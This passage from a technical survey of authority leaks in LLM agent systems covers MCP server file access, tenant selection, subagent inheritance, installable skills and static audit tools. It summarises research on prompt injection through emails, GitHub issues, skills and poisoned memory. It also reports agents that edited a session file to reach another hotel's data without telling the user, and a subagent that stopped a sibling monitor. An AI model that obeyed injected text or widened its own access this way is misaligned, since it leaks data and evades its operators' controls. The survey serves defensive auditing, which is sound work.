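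Huang and colleagues started with 21,097 listings from nine registries. Only 7,222 were local open-source servers that they could try to run, and 4,806 of those reached classification. Of these, 787 (16.4 percent) showed some file access although their main purpose was something else. This share helps identify servers for further screening but does not measure leaks, because many tools legitimately save notes or settings. Static analysis flagged 2,818 of the 4,292 servers for which it returned results. The three-case test confirmed 150 faults, counting each pairing of a tool and a boundary separately. The researchers reported 13 findings to maintainers. Their count includes two published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Git server, one of which someone else had reported first.

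About 62 percent of the static findings concerned checks that might be bypassable. In one known case, the check compared only the beginning of a path, so permission for `/work/app` also covered `/work/app-secrets`. But only 38 of the 150 confirmed faults involved bypassing an explicit check. An ordinary path was enough to trigger 144 of the 150, and the other six needed a path hidden inside a valid document or similar file.

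The estimated boundary is the weak point, because a language model drafts it and nobody measured its accuracy. MCP-FSD will flag legitimate access if the boundary is too narrow and miss leaks if it is too wide. It also mostly misses damage that never appears in a reply, such as an overwritten file. The 150 confirmed faults are good evidence that the problem is real, but they do not show how common it is among MCP servers.

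### Who fills in the customer's identifier

Many businesses keep several customers' data in one database. Each customer is a *tenant*, and software usually selects one by passing an identifier such as `hotel_id`. The server checks that the caller may see that hotel, but if the caller may see several, a language model can choose the wrong one and still pass the check.

The hotel experiments by Baig and colleagues, part of which came up earlier, tested this directly. The caller could access three hotels but was working in one. The researchers compared two versions of a tool:

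```
get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)   # the model chooses the hotel
get_reservations(limit)             # the session fixes the hotel
```

They also tried the first version with a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. The whole experiment had 373 trials with eight model configurations. The table covers the trials in which the user made a plausible request for another hotel's figures.

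| Version | Trials that returned another hotel's data |
|---|---|
| Model chooses the hotel | 26 of 41 |
| Model chooses, with the instruction | 0 of 33 |
| Session fixes the hotel | 0 of 56 through the tool, 12 of 56 around it |

The instruction worked well on the models that received it. Claude returned the other hotel's data in all 18 trials without it and in none of 18 with it. But the researchers did not test the instruction on Gemini, and the result is still consistent with a leak rate of up to 10 percent. Removing `hotel_id` leaves the model no argument in which to name another hotel, however persuasive the request. AWS's external ID works for the same reason when ordinary code selects it.

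The 12 remaining disclosures came from agents that could also run shell commands. The experiment stored the session's hotel in a plain file, and these agents switched the session to a different hotel, then called the tool again. None told the user. Seven edited the original file in place, so the researchers' first detector, which looked for a changed file location, found only the other five. Removing a tool argument therefore doesn't prevent a leak if the agent can change the value elsewhere. The production service carries the session's hotel in a signed token (see the section on narrowing delegated authority), and it rejected the altered tokens the researchers sent.

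The session also has to specify a single hotel, as it did in the experiment. The formal goal Baig and colleagues set for their design is weaker, because it permits data from any hotel the caller may access.

Even then, the tool's database query can leak. A query may correctly select one hotel's reservations, then attach guest details from a shared table without applying the same limit. In the production database, which the researchers' company operates, 15.72 percent of the rows in one such relationship crossed from one tenant to another. The limit has to apply to every table the query uses.

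We can't simply remove the payee argument from the accounts agent's tool call, because the agent has to indicate whom to pay. The agent could pass an invoice number instead of an account number, and ordinary code could look up the supplier's verified account. An injected email might still make the agent choose the wrong invoice, but it could no longer introduce a new account number.

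## Leaks through delegation to subagents

The accounts agent held the payment tool itself, so an auditor only had to examine one agent and one call. When an agent hands part of its task to a subagent, the auditor also has to find out what the subagent received when it started. Frameworks differ widely in what they give subagents, and some pass on far more than the task needs.

### What a child can receive

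The agent that starts a subagent is its *parent*, and the subagent is the *child*. Suppose the orchestrator in the invoice assistant starts a child to summarize one invoice. Each thing the orchestrator passes to the child adds edges to the authority graph.

| The child receives | Edges to add | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| a task | parent sends messages to child | text from a stranger's email shapes the task |
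| tools | child may call each tool | the child can send mail |
| credentials | child acts as that identity | the child has every right of the company's mail login |
| the parent's conversation | conversation is read by child | the child has the text of contracts that the parent opened earlier |
| shared memory | memory is read by child; child writes to memory if it can save notes | the child can leave instructions for later agents |
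| the right to start agents | child may call the start function; child sends messages to the new agent | the new agent may have tools that the child lacks |
| the right to stop agents | child may call the stop function | the child can end an agent that watches for fraud |

Auditors should take special care with the right to stop agents, because an agent that holds it may be able to remove a safeguard. If an outsider can influence a subagent that can stop a fraud monitor, the auditor should calculate the graph as though the monitor did not exist.

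A message can also gain authority when an agent passes it to a subagent. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents, including the commercial products Claude Code and Codex, and found that all six could present text from an outside file to a subagent as if the user had written it. This was a research test, not an incident, but it means that a "user" label in a subagent's context is weak evidence of who made the request.

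The child's reply adds an edge back to the parent. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes subagents as confused deputies whose reports make an outsider's request look like the output of a trusted agent. In its tests, a malicious web page led the frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT to run harmful code 45 to 64 percent of the time, averaged across models. Newer models may do better, but the reply edge remains wherever a parent reads its child's answer. Android's IPC Inspection had the same gap because it did not reduce an app's rights when a reply arrived.

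### Three invariants and four faults

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, model how agents start one another and apply the model to three open-source frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. In the model, agents form a tree with a main agent at the root, and every other agent has one parent. Each agent has a role, such as retrieval or verification, that determines which tools and services it may use. Each agent also has structural rights, such as the right to start, stop or message other agents.

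Other settings specify whether a subagent inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part, or none, and whether it exists for one task or persists. A *session-based* subagent holds a continuing conversation, while a *task-oriented* one does a single piece of work and returns the result.

A secure framework has to preserve three invariants, which are conditions that must always hold:

- *Termination scope*: agent *a* may stop agent *b* only if *a* has the right to stop agents and is either *b*'s parent or the main agent.
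- *Memory isolation*: what *b* inherits from its parent *a* must match its memory setting. With full inheritance, `m(b) ⊆ m(a)`, where `m` is an agent's memory. With partial inheritance, `m(b)` must lie within the part that *a* selected. With no inheritance, *b* receives nothing.
- *Resource access*: `Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))`, where `ρ(b)` is *b*'s role and `τ` gives the resources that the role may use.

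The last condition compares the child with its role, not with its parent, so a broad role could give a child a tool that its parent lacks without breaking any invariant. The repair that Cai and colleagues propose addresses this with a registry that checks each call and stops a parent from granting anything it does not hold.

They demonstrated four faults on OpenClaw, a popular personal agent:

1. *Unrestricted memory inheritance.* The researchers told the main agent to read a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then started a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they sent it the word, it read the file, although nobody had given it that rule.
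2. *Missing resource control.* Subagents received every tool except four that manage sessions. One subagent, whose initial task did not involve running commands, made a disguised program executable, ran it, and set it to start at each login.
3. *Stale memory.* The main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe. A subagent changed the file, and the record stayed as it was.
4. *Unauthorized termination.* A subagent that reported Bitcoin prices stopped another that tracked them, simply because a message told it to. The two were siblings, so neither had authority over the other.

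The other two frameworks share only some of these faults.

| Fault | OpenClaw | Hermes | Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | yes | limited to what the parent includes | limited to what the parent includes |
| Missing resource control | yes | yes, but harder to exploit | yes, but harder to exploit |
| Stale memory | yes | yes | yes |
| Stopping a sibling | yes | does not apply | does not apply |

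Hermes and Agent Zero avoid the termination fault because they have no session-based subagents. Cai and colleagues point out that no check prevents the fault, so it could appear if developers add session-based subagents.

The faults also appeared on OpenClaw with models from five more vendors, which supports the conclusion that the framework causes them. The demonstrations do not show how often a real attack would succeed, because the researchers gave the agents their instructions directly and assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent. The researchers also turned on command-line access, which matters for the second fault.

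### Why deleting the text from the parent is not enough

Suppose a stranger's email puts an instruction into the main agent's conversation, and every new subagent starts with a complete copy of its parent's context. Each subagent that the main agent starts after the email arrives then receives the instruction, and so do all of that subagent's descendants, without the stranger having to contact any of them.

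The chain breaks if a parent passes on only a short written task that omits the instruction. It is also shorter in OpenClaw than the general argument suggests. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenClaw by default withholds from subagents the tool that starts new sessions, so the instruction would normally spread only to the main agent's children.

Cleaning the parent later does not help a child that is already running:

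| Time | Event | In the parent? | In the child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the email arrives | yes | no child yet |
| 2 | the parent starts a child | yes | yes |
| 3 | an operator deletes the instruction from the parent | no | yes |
| 4 | the child chooses its next tool call | no | yes |

The child received a separate copy at time 2, and the framework does not update it. A user's correction does not reach the child for the same reason. If the user tells the parent at time 3 not to contact a supplier after all, the child may still send the message.

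Cai and colleagues propose a shared log in which the parent marks pieces of memory as revoked. Before acting on an inherited piece, the child checks the log for a later revocation. The framework's code should make this check, because a manipulated model might skip it. Even then, the check would probably miss an instruction that the child had already rewritten in its own notes.

Stopping every descendant and restarting from a clean context is cruder but more reliable, provided the stop signal reaches them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that subagents can keep running, unseen, after someone terminates their supervisor. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reports that stopping a parent in Claude Code also stops its children.

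### Inheritance rules in coding agents

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) studied 13 open-source coding agents and observed that delegation is becoming an ordinary tool that the model can call. The code behind that tool determines what the subagent inherits. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven systems, mostly coding agents, in their July 2026 releases. For Claude Code, they used a circulated snapshot. The table gives the inheritance rules for seven of the systems.

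| System | Conversation | Tools and permissions | Can the child start its own children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | a fork of the parent's context | background workers have a fixed list of 16 tools | yes |
| Codex | all of it, the last few turns, or none | the parent's sandbox and command policy, with a filtered tool list | yes, and the system tracks the depth |
| Hermes | none | only tools that the parent also has, minus six; the parent's credentials | not by default |
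| Mistral Vibe | none | only profiles marked for subagents; the parent's stored approvals | no |
| OpenCode | a new session | the parent's `deny` rules and its rules on outside directories | not by default |
| OpenHands | a new event log | whatever the child's own definition file lists | yes |
| OpenClaw | a new session | set for each session | yes |

A subagent can start with an empty conversation and still inherit rights from its parent. A Hermes subagent starts without its parent's history but with its parent's credentials, and a Mistral Vibe subagent starts with the approvals that a user gave its parent. An auditor therefore has to record each kind of inheritance separately.

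The OpenClaw row conflicts with Cai and colleagues, who saw a child follow a rule from its parent's conversation and who list the start function among the tools children lack. The two groups may have examined different versions or different ways of starting a child. An auditor can easily use the popcorn test to check whether children inherit such rules in a particular installation, by putting a harmless rule in the parent's conversation and seeing whether a new child follows it.

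The two studies' findings on Hermes are easier to reconcile. Giving a child only tools that its parent has prevents *widening*, in which the child can do something the parent cannot, but not *excess*, in which the child can do more than its task requires. Gemini CLI's built-in generalist subagent is probably an example of excess, because it has access to every registered tool.

### A child that can do more than its parent

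OpenCode's inheritance rule can give a subagent more authority than its parent. Each permission rule is set to `allow`, `deny` or `ask`, which requires a user to approve the action. A subagent inherits its parent's `deny` rules but not its ordinary `ask` rules. Most actions inside a project are allowed by default, and a developer can set different rules for each agent, so a subagent may be able to take an action without the approval its parent would need.

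Suppose a developer sets up an agent called `triage` to read bug reports from the public. It is not allowed to use the file editor and must ask before running a shell command. It can start a second agent, `worker`, for which the developer wrote no rules.

| Action | `triage` | `worker` as a child of `triage` |
|---|---|---|
| edit a file | `deny` | `deny`, inherited |
| run a shell command | `ask` | `allow`, by default |

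The system runs overnight with no user present, and OpenCode rejects every request for approval in such runs.

1. A stranger submits a bug report that asks for a shell command.
2. `triage` tries to run the command. Nobody can approve it, so OpenCode rejects the call.
3. `triage` gives the command to `worker` as a task.
4. `worker` runs it, because no rule requires approval.

The child could run shell commands freely that night, although its parent could not run any. The inherited ban on editing may not help much, since shell commands can also change files. In the authority graph, the direct route to the shell requires both influence over `triage` and a user's approval, while the route through `worker` requires only the influence.

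This case is inferred from the rules that Barbaste and colleagues describe, not from an observed attack. The developer could prevent it by requiring approval for shell commands in the settings that apply to all agents. A general fix would give the child the stricter of its parent's rule and its own, where the order from strictest to least strict is `deny`, `ask`, `allow`. OpenCode also contains a newer permission engine that denies unlisted actions by default, which would stop `worker` at step 4.

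### Trust in installed skills

A subagent with a fresh conversation can still start with text written by an outsider. Many agents load *skills*, installable packages of instructions, code and other files for a particular kind of task. Anyone can publish a skill in a public marketplace. Once a user installs one, the framework can load its instructions in later tasks. A skill attached to a subagent's role affects every subagent that starts in that role. The graph needs edges from the skill's author to the skill and from the skill to each agent that can load it.

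In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-source agents with TrustProbe, which finds paths in an agent's source code that could lead from a skill's text to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. It then writes test skills that contain a unique marker. TrustProbe reports a vulnerability only if the marker reaches the operation and the researchers confirm a harmful effect.

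Of 1,566 candidate paths, 104 passed both tests. They included 49 ways to run an attacker's command, 27 to disclose files and 22 to change them. OpenClaw had the most, with 24, and every agent had at least one. All the tests used the same inexpensive model, and a more cautious one might have refused some of the instructions.

The main tests used permissive settings. Eight of the agents, which accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities, let users require approval for actions. When Wang and colleagues switched these agents to the strictest settings that worked without a user present, 31 of the 89 attacks (35 percent) still succeeded. In some cases the code never checked the approval policy, and in others the policy did not cover the operation. OpenClaw has a setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill, so they run without asking the user.

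The researchers also pasted the text of each successful test skill into an ordinary user message, and only 33 of the 104 attacks worked again. They conclude that loading text as a skill makes an agent more likely to follow it. That is plausible because some frameworks explicitly tell the model to read a matching skill and follow it. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers selected these 104 attacks for having worked as skills and did not rerun them as skills to see how many would fail by chance.

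In a further test with 633 real skills, 743 of 2,963 runs (25 percent) used one of the vulnerable paths. Many legitimate skills need to run commands, so the skills in these runs were not necessarily malicious, but a malicious skill could exploit the same code. Small edits turned 15 of the skills into working attacks.

Whether a skill leaks authority by running a command depends on what the user agreed to when installing it. Wang and colleagues require at least one of three safeguards: the framework validates the skill's text for that operation, the user has consented to that kind of use, or the code that checks the operation can still identify the request as coming from a skill. This is a reasonable minimum policy, though broad consent at installation would satisfy it and still leave the user exposed.

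### A compromised agent and a harmful effect

All these paths let an attacker influence an agent, but the influence causes harm only if a tool carries out the resulting request. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) measures influence and execution separately. Its pipeline, built in LangGraph, has four parts: a Supervisor that passes each task along in a fixed order, a Researcher that retrieves documents, a Validator that approves or rejects the proposed action, and an Executor that carries out approved actions on a database of email records. Only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model.

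The experimenters ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times under each condition. In one attack, they replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything. In the other, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. They ran both attacks with and without authorization at the Executor. This authorization consisted of a signed, single-use token for each task and a separate policy check.

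| Attack | Authorization | Unsafe tasks that got past the Validator | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | on | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval | off | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Forged approval | on | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The second row is the main result. The Executor carried out no unsafe action even though the Validator was fully compromised. The researchers replaced the model outright, so the 100 percent in that row does not measure how easily a model can be fooled.

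They then gave the attacker the secret key for signing tokens and tested the two halves of the authorization, the token and the policy check, separately in a single run of the 60 tasks. The token alone stopped no unsafe actions because the attacker could sign a valid one, while the policy check alone stopped all of them. The check never read the retrieved documents, so their wording could not influence it.

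The zero result depends on the policy being right. In all these runs, the policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the tasks. They repeated both attacks with a second policy that considered only the proposed action and the resources involved, not the labels. The result was the same, but the same group wrote the second policy, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the code enforces a correct policy when given one. It does not test an attack that requests an action the policy allows, such as paying the wrong approved supplier.

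The Validator treated the forged approval as suspicious and rejected about half of the safe tasks along with the unsafe ones. The drop in wrongful rejections from 59 to 49 percent is probably chance, because authorization can only block tasks that the Validator has approved. Another model call that removed forged approvals before the Validator read them cut wrongful rejections from 49 to 7 percent. The Validator then approved 4 percent of the unsafe tasks, and the Executor blocked those. The forgeries were easy to recognize, so subtler ones might get past both models more often.

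### What frameworks provide for delegation

Few frameworks include a check like the Executor's. *Delegation Without Trust* compares LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP's authorization rules against four threats: a misused deputy, a stolen credential, injected text that obtains wider rights, and a compromised subagent with more rights than its task needs. The two researchers ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells software to control agents' access.

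By default, the three frameworks prevented none of the threats. MCP did slightly better on stolen credentials, because it ties each access token to one server.

The study also lists eight requirements for safe delegation. Every right should be traceable to a person's grant, and each handover should only narrow the rights. Credentials should work only for their holder, expire soon, rotate automatically and be easy to revoke. A tamper-evident log should record each privileged action, and software outside the model should decide whether to allow it. The three frameworks met none of these requirements by default, though developers can add controls. MCP fully met only the requirement for short-lived credentials and had no rule for narrowing rights at each handover. The study's other ratings of MCP are less dependable because two of its tables disagree about key rotation, revocation and logging.

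Researchers simulated 2,000 delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions to estimate the damage a compromised subagent could do. A subagent that received its parent's whole credential could perform all 8,100 actions, while one that received rights only for its own task could perform 1.5 on average. The size of this gap results from how the researchers built the simulation, so it does not predict the damage in a real company. More generally, when a parent shares its credential with a subagent, every tool the company adds to that credential also becomes available to whoever controls the subagent.

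## Static audits of code, configuration and tool descriptions

An auditor can look for all of these leaks before anyone runs the agent. In a static audit, software builds an authority graph from source code, configuration files and tool descriptions, then searches it for paths that the policy forbids. Each current audit tool can find only some of the graph's edges.

### Finding agents and tools

The auditor first needs a list of the agents and of the tools that each one can call. Conventional code analyzers often miss these connections, because agent frameworks create them through declarations instead of function calls. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, give the example of a program with two agents. In simplified form, it looks like this:

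```
ops      = Agent(tools=[send_email])     # a person must approve each email
research = Agent(tools=[web_search], handoffs=[ops])
run(research, request, session=notes)
```

The `research` agent searches the web and can hand its work over to `ops`, which can send email. No line calls `ops` or `send_email`, so an ordinary call graph has no path from a web page to an outgoing email. AgentFlow has rules for the declarations of five frameworks and turns them into edges:

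| Declaration | Edges |
|---|---|
| `tools=[web_search]` | `research` may call `web_search`, and the results reach `research` |
| `handoffs=[ops]` | `research` sends messages to `ops` |
| `tools=[send_email]` | `ops` may call `send_email` after approval |
| `session=notes` | both agents read and write the shared notes |

The graph now shows the path from the web to the email, with human approval on its last edge. The code alone can't show whether the model will ever take this path, so AgentFlow over-approximates by including every transfer the program permits. Across 5,399 real agent programs, it reported 238 risky paths from prompts to tools.

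*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that analyzers recognize the entry points of common web frameworks but miss many of the ways MCP servers register tools. It also analyzes the return direction, in which a tool fetches outside text and passes it to the agent. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a scanner that first finds data flows from an input to a dangerous operation with no sanitization in between, then ties each flow to a named tool in a second pass. Without the second pass, an auditor would know that a server contains a dangerous function but not which tool's node in the graph should have the edge.

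### Labeling each tool

A list of tools does not show which combinations are dangerous, so the auditor labels each tool by what it can do.

| Label | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| untrusted input | Can an outsider write text that the tool returns? | reading an inbox |
| private reader | Can the tool return data that outsiders may not have? | `read_contracts` |
| outbound | Can the tool carry data to someone outside? | `send_mail` |
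| state-changing | Can the tool alter something that matters? | `pay` |

One tool can have several labels. A tool that runs shell commands usually has all four. A tool that fetches any web address the model supplies should have at least two, since the address itself can carry data out.

How much a tool can leak also depends on the arguments it accepts. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) rates each argument by how much it can express, and distinguishes free text, file paths, web addresses and commands. For example, an outbound tool that accepts only an invoice number can leak far less than one that accepts a whole message.

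### The GitHub case and toxic flow analysis

An attack on agents that use GitHub, the code-hosting service, shows why labels have to be read together. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, describes it as follows:

1. An attacker posts an issue, GitHub's form of bug report, that contains hidden instructions.
2. A user's agent reads the issue through its GitHub tools.
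3. The agent follows the instructions and reads sensitive data in a repository that it can access.
4. The agent sends the data to a place where the attacker can get it.

The attack can work even when no tool is malicious, as long as the agent combines untrusted input, access to private data and a way to send data out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Invariant Labs developed *toxic flow analysis* to find such combinations in advance. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) divides it into two steps. The software first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, and marks how trustworthy each tool's content is, how sensitive its data is, and whether the tool can send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would break a security rule. The graph can also include records from agents already in use, so the method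 is not purely static.

The number of tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Suppose an assistant has 5 tools that bring in untrusted text, 8 that read private data and 4 that send data out, with no tool in two groups. Approving the tools individually takes 17 decisions. A leak like the GitHub one needs a tool from each group, and there are 5 × 8 × 4 = 160 such triples. If one agent has all 17 tools, the auditor has to treat every triple as a possible path.

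By the same arithmetic, removing one outbound tool eliminates the most triples (40, compared with 32 for an untrusted-input tool and 20 for a private reader). Invariant Labs argues that an auditor has to consider every possible combination of tools, which for 17 tools means 131,072 subsets. Labeling the tools reduces this to a manageable number.

Triples don't cover every leak. The assistant also has 8 × 4 = 32 pairs that could send private data to the wrong person without any attacker, just as the orchestrator in the invoice assistant could send a contract to the wrong person. To inject a payment, an attacker needs only an untrusted input and a state-changing tool.

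Neither company's announcement reports how often the method misses toxic flows or raises false alarms. The software consultancy Thoughtworks described the technique as "still in its early stages" in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025). Invariant Labs released it in a scanner called MCP-scan, which flagged only 4 of the 120 malicious servers generated for *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025). All 4 had poisoned tool descriptions. That test measures how well the scanner recognizes malicious servers, whereas toxic flow analysis looks for dangerous combinations of benign ones. Still, an auditor shouldn't take a clean MCP-scan report as evidence that a server is harmless.

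### Ranking the paths

Once the tools have labels and the graph has edges, the auditor searches for paths using the reachability calculation described earlier. A developer will probably ignore 160 separate warnings, so the auditor should group paths that share a repair. In the example, grouping by outbound tool gives 4 groups of 40.

Shukla and colleagues rank each sensitive operation by its severity, its exposure to user-controlled input, and the sensitivity of the data it can reach. An approval on the path should lower an operation's rank if the reviewer can see the real recipient and content. The number of agents an attacker would have to manipulate, which Snyder called the conspiracy, could break ties.

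### The MCP-SEC census

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how many public MCP tools could serve as parts of such paths. Their system, MCP-SEC, worked in three stages:

1. It collected 1,360 servers from three public directories and asked each for its tool list, which gave 12,230 tools.
2. A language model read the names, descriptions and argument schemas of all of a server's tools together, and decided which tools could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Three reviewers checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools.
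3. MCP-SEC had an agent call each flagged tool by name, with planted fake secrets where possible. The model and the reviewers then checked the logs to see whether the tool had really done what its label said.

The last stage confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7 percent) across 370 servers (27.2 percent). Of these tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two servers offered all three capabilities, so most attacks would have to combine tools from different servers.

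In the second stage, the reviewers agreed with 85.5 percent of the labels the model assigned (precision), and the model assigned 98.0 percent of the labels the reviewers decided were correct (recall). But the reviewers saw the model's summary, reasoning and answer while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

The drop from 5,666 tools to 1,062 does not mean that the other 4,604 are safe, because about 30 percent of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to obtain, and others failed to run. The outbound count also looks low. Only 6 of the 487 tools that bring in outside text have the outbound label, although any tool that fetches an arbitrary web address can send data in the address.

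The census counts tools that an attack could use, not working attacks on deployed agents. There are about 37.6 million ways to choose one confirmed tool of each kind, but nobody runs an agent with all of these tools. A real leak occurs only if one agent has all three kinds of tool, an attacker places text where the agent will read it, the model follows that text, and the settings allow the calls to run. MCP-SEC did not measure how often these conditions occur together.

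Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, mostly from popular tools, and tried each ten times with automatic approval. Nine worked at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The results depended heavily on the model. In a further test of one chain, every attempt failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while most succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These tests show that tools can be combined into working chains, but they don't measure how many installed agents would leak.

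### Faults inside a tool

MCP-SEC analyzes each tool by its labels, without examining its code. Other scanners inspect the code, where a fault like the one in `git_add` can give a single tool more access than its description suggests.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes four scanners that feed a shared set of 57 rules. One traces values through Python code, from a function's arguments to dangerous operations such as running a command. The other three look for exposed passwords and keys, risky MCP settings such as write access to an entire disk, and excessive system privileges.

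Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. A finding in a tool function starts at 0.90, compared with 0.55 in ordinary code, because a model may supply the tool's arguments. If the code appears to clean the input first, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20. It hides findings that score below 0.30.

This scoring reduces false alarms but could also hide real faults. One of the checks that lowers the score is Python's `isinstance()`, which only tests a value's type. If a tool confirms that its input is text and then executes that text as code, the type check neither makes the tool safer nor shows that the execution is authorized. The score would still fall to 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and the finding would disappear unless another rule raised it.

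On 22 samples with 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws with no false alarms. All six false alarms came from rules about MCP settings. The results are encouraging, but the group that built Agent Audit also built the benchmark. (The section on dynamic tests covers another test of Agent Audit.)

Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. It can report that a tool runs unchecked commands, but it can't connect the inbox to the reader or the reader to the orchestrator, so it would find none of the three leaks in the invoice assistant.

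### The context of a sensitive operation

A tool can contain a dangerous operation that nobody can misuse. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that all run a command. The first runs whatever the agent supplies, the second replaces the agent's input with a fixed value before running it, and the third checks the input against a list of allowed commands. A scanner that only searches for the operation would report all three alike.

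Despite the paper's title, Cui's analyzer, AgentSecGraph, starts from a predefined list of sensitive operations. For each match, it builds a small graph showing which input might influence the operation, which checks might restrict it, and what effect it could have outside the program. It builds no graph for an operation missing from the list, so someone has to keep the list up to date, as with the Android tools.

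AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 code repositories in about 51 minutes. It found an input that might influence the operation in 41 percent of cases, and a possible check in 13 percent. These percentages describe what the analyzer could recover, so they don't measure how many operations are vulnerable.

Its coverage was weakest for external tool calls and privileges, which matter most to an authority audit. It traced an input for 84 percent of operations that write files but only 11 percent of calls to external tools, and it recovered no information about the privileges under which the operations run. An auditor would therefore have to add the "acts as" edges from other sources, such as the cloud permission analyses described earlier.

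Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviors in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities. The sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the results are a good reason not to report every match as a leak.

### Agent-BOM's path rules

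An organization may also want to know how a leak happened. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Agent-BOM, a graph with two layers, named after the bill of materials (BOM), an inventory of a product's parts. The static layer contains agents, code, models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The run-time layer records what happened during a task, including the outside text that arrived, the agent's goal and context, its decisions, and its actions. Edges between the layers show, for example, which decision selected which tool.

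A rule for finding a violation has four parts:

`rule = (entry, backward trace, forward trace, conditions)`

For the invoice assistant, an auditor could write a rule whose entry is any call to `send_mail`. The rule would trace backward from the call to the text that led to it, and forward to where the message went. The conditions might be that the text came from an outsider, that the message contained contract text, and that nobody approved the message. If all three hold, the auditor has found a violation, and the traces show how it happened.

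In one of the case studies, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and ran the command. A log of the later session alone would not show where the command came from. Agent-BOM traced the deletion back through the memory entry to the attacker's original message.

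The researchers reproduced four attack scenarios on OpenClaw, and Agent-BOM reconstructed all four. They don't report how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms on ordinary use, so its accuracy is unknown. The graph also depends on good records, so if a framework doesn't log what an agent writes to memory, the trace ends there. The run-time layer needs the agent to have acted, so only the static layer can help before deployment.

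### From findings to patches

Some systems repair the code after auditing it. The pipeline by Shukla and colleagues finds agents and tools in the source code of two frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, and marks each piece of data with a list of ones and zeros, one for each kind of sensitive information. The marks spread along the graph:

`label(v) = label(v) OR label(u1) OR label(u2) OR ...`

Here `u1`, `u2` and so on are the nodes that feed data into `v`. Suppose the first position stands for personal data and the second for credentials. A summary that draws on an employee record, marked `(1,0)`, and a settings file, marked `(0,1)`, gets the mark `(1,1)`. The formula never removes a mark, so even a one-word summary would get `(1,1)`, which errs toward false alarms. However, a language model assigns the initial marks, and if it misses a sensitive file, the formula has no mark to pass on from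 that file.

The pipeline then patches the riskiest paths and attacks the patched application to see whether data still escapes. If it does, the pipeline patches again, for up to ten rounds. Some patches rewrite prompts to tell the model not to disclose secrets. Others narrow a tool's arguments or restrict where it can send data, and only these still work if the model ignores its instructions.

In tests on five applications, three of which the researchers had written themselves, the patches stopped all leaks from simple attacks and reduced leaks by 91 percent when attackers used urgency or other pressure. The researchers used the same categories of attack to guide the repairs and to measure them, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often. The pipeline also runs harmless requests after each repair, which is useful because an assistant that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect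 score.

### What each method can see

The methods take different inputs, so they see different edges.

| Method | Input | Edges or facts it can recover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic flow analysis | installed tools and servers, optionally run-time records | possible sequences of tool calls | no published error rates |
| MCP-SEC | tool descriptions, then test runs | labels for single tools | which tools share an agent |
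| AgentFlow | source code that uses one of five frameworks | agents to tools, handoffs, shared memory, approvals | what the model will choose |
| Agent Audit | Python code and configuration files | an argument to a dangerous operation in the same function | paths between tools or agents |
| AgentSecGraph | source code | nearby inputs and checks around a sensitive operation | privileges |
| Agent-BOM | code, configuration and run-time records | the chain of events behind an action | paths that nobody has taken yet |
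| Hardening pipeline | source code that uses one of two frameworks | agents, tools, memory and messages between agents | sensitive data that the model fails to mark |

No single row of the table is enough to audit the invoice assistant. A reasonable audit would take the agents and handoffs from a tool like AgentFlow, check each tool's code with a scanner like Agent Audit, and add credentials from a permission analysis. The auditor would still have to draw the edge from the outsider to the inbox by hand, as with BloodHound.

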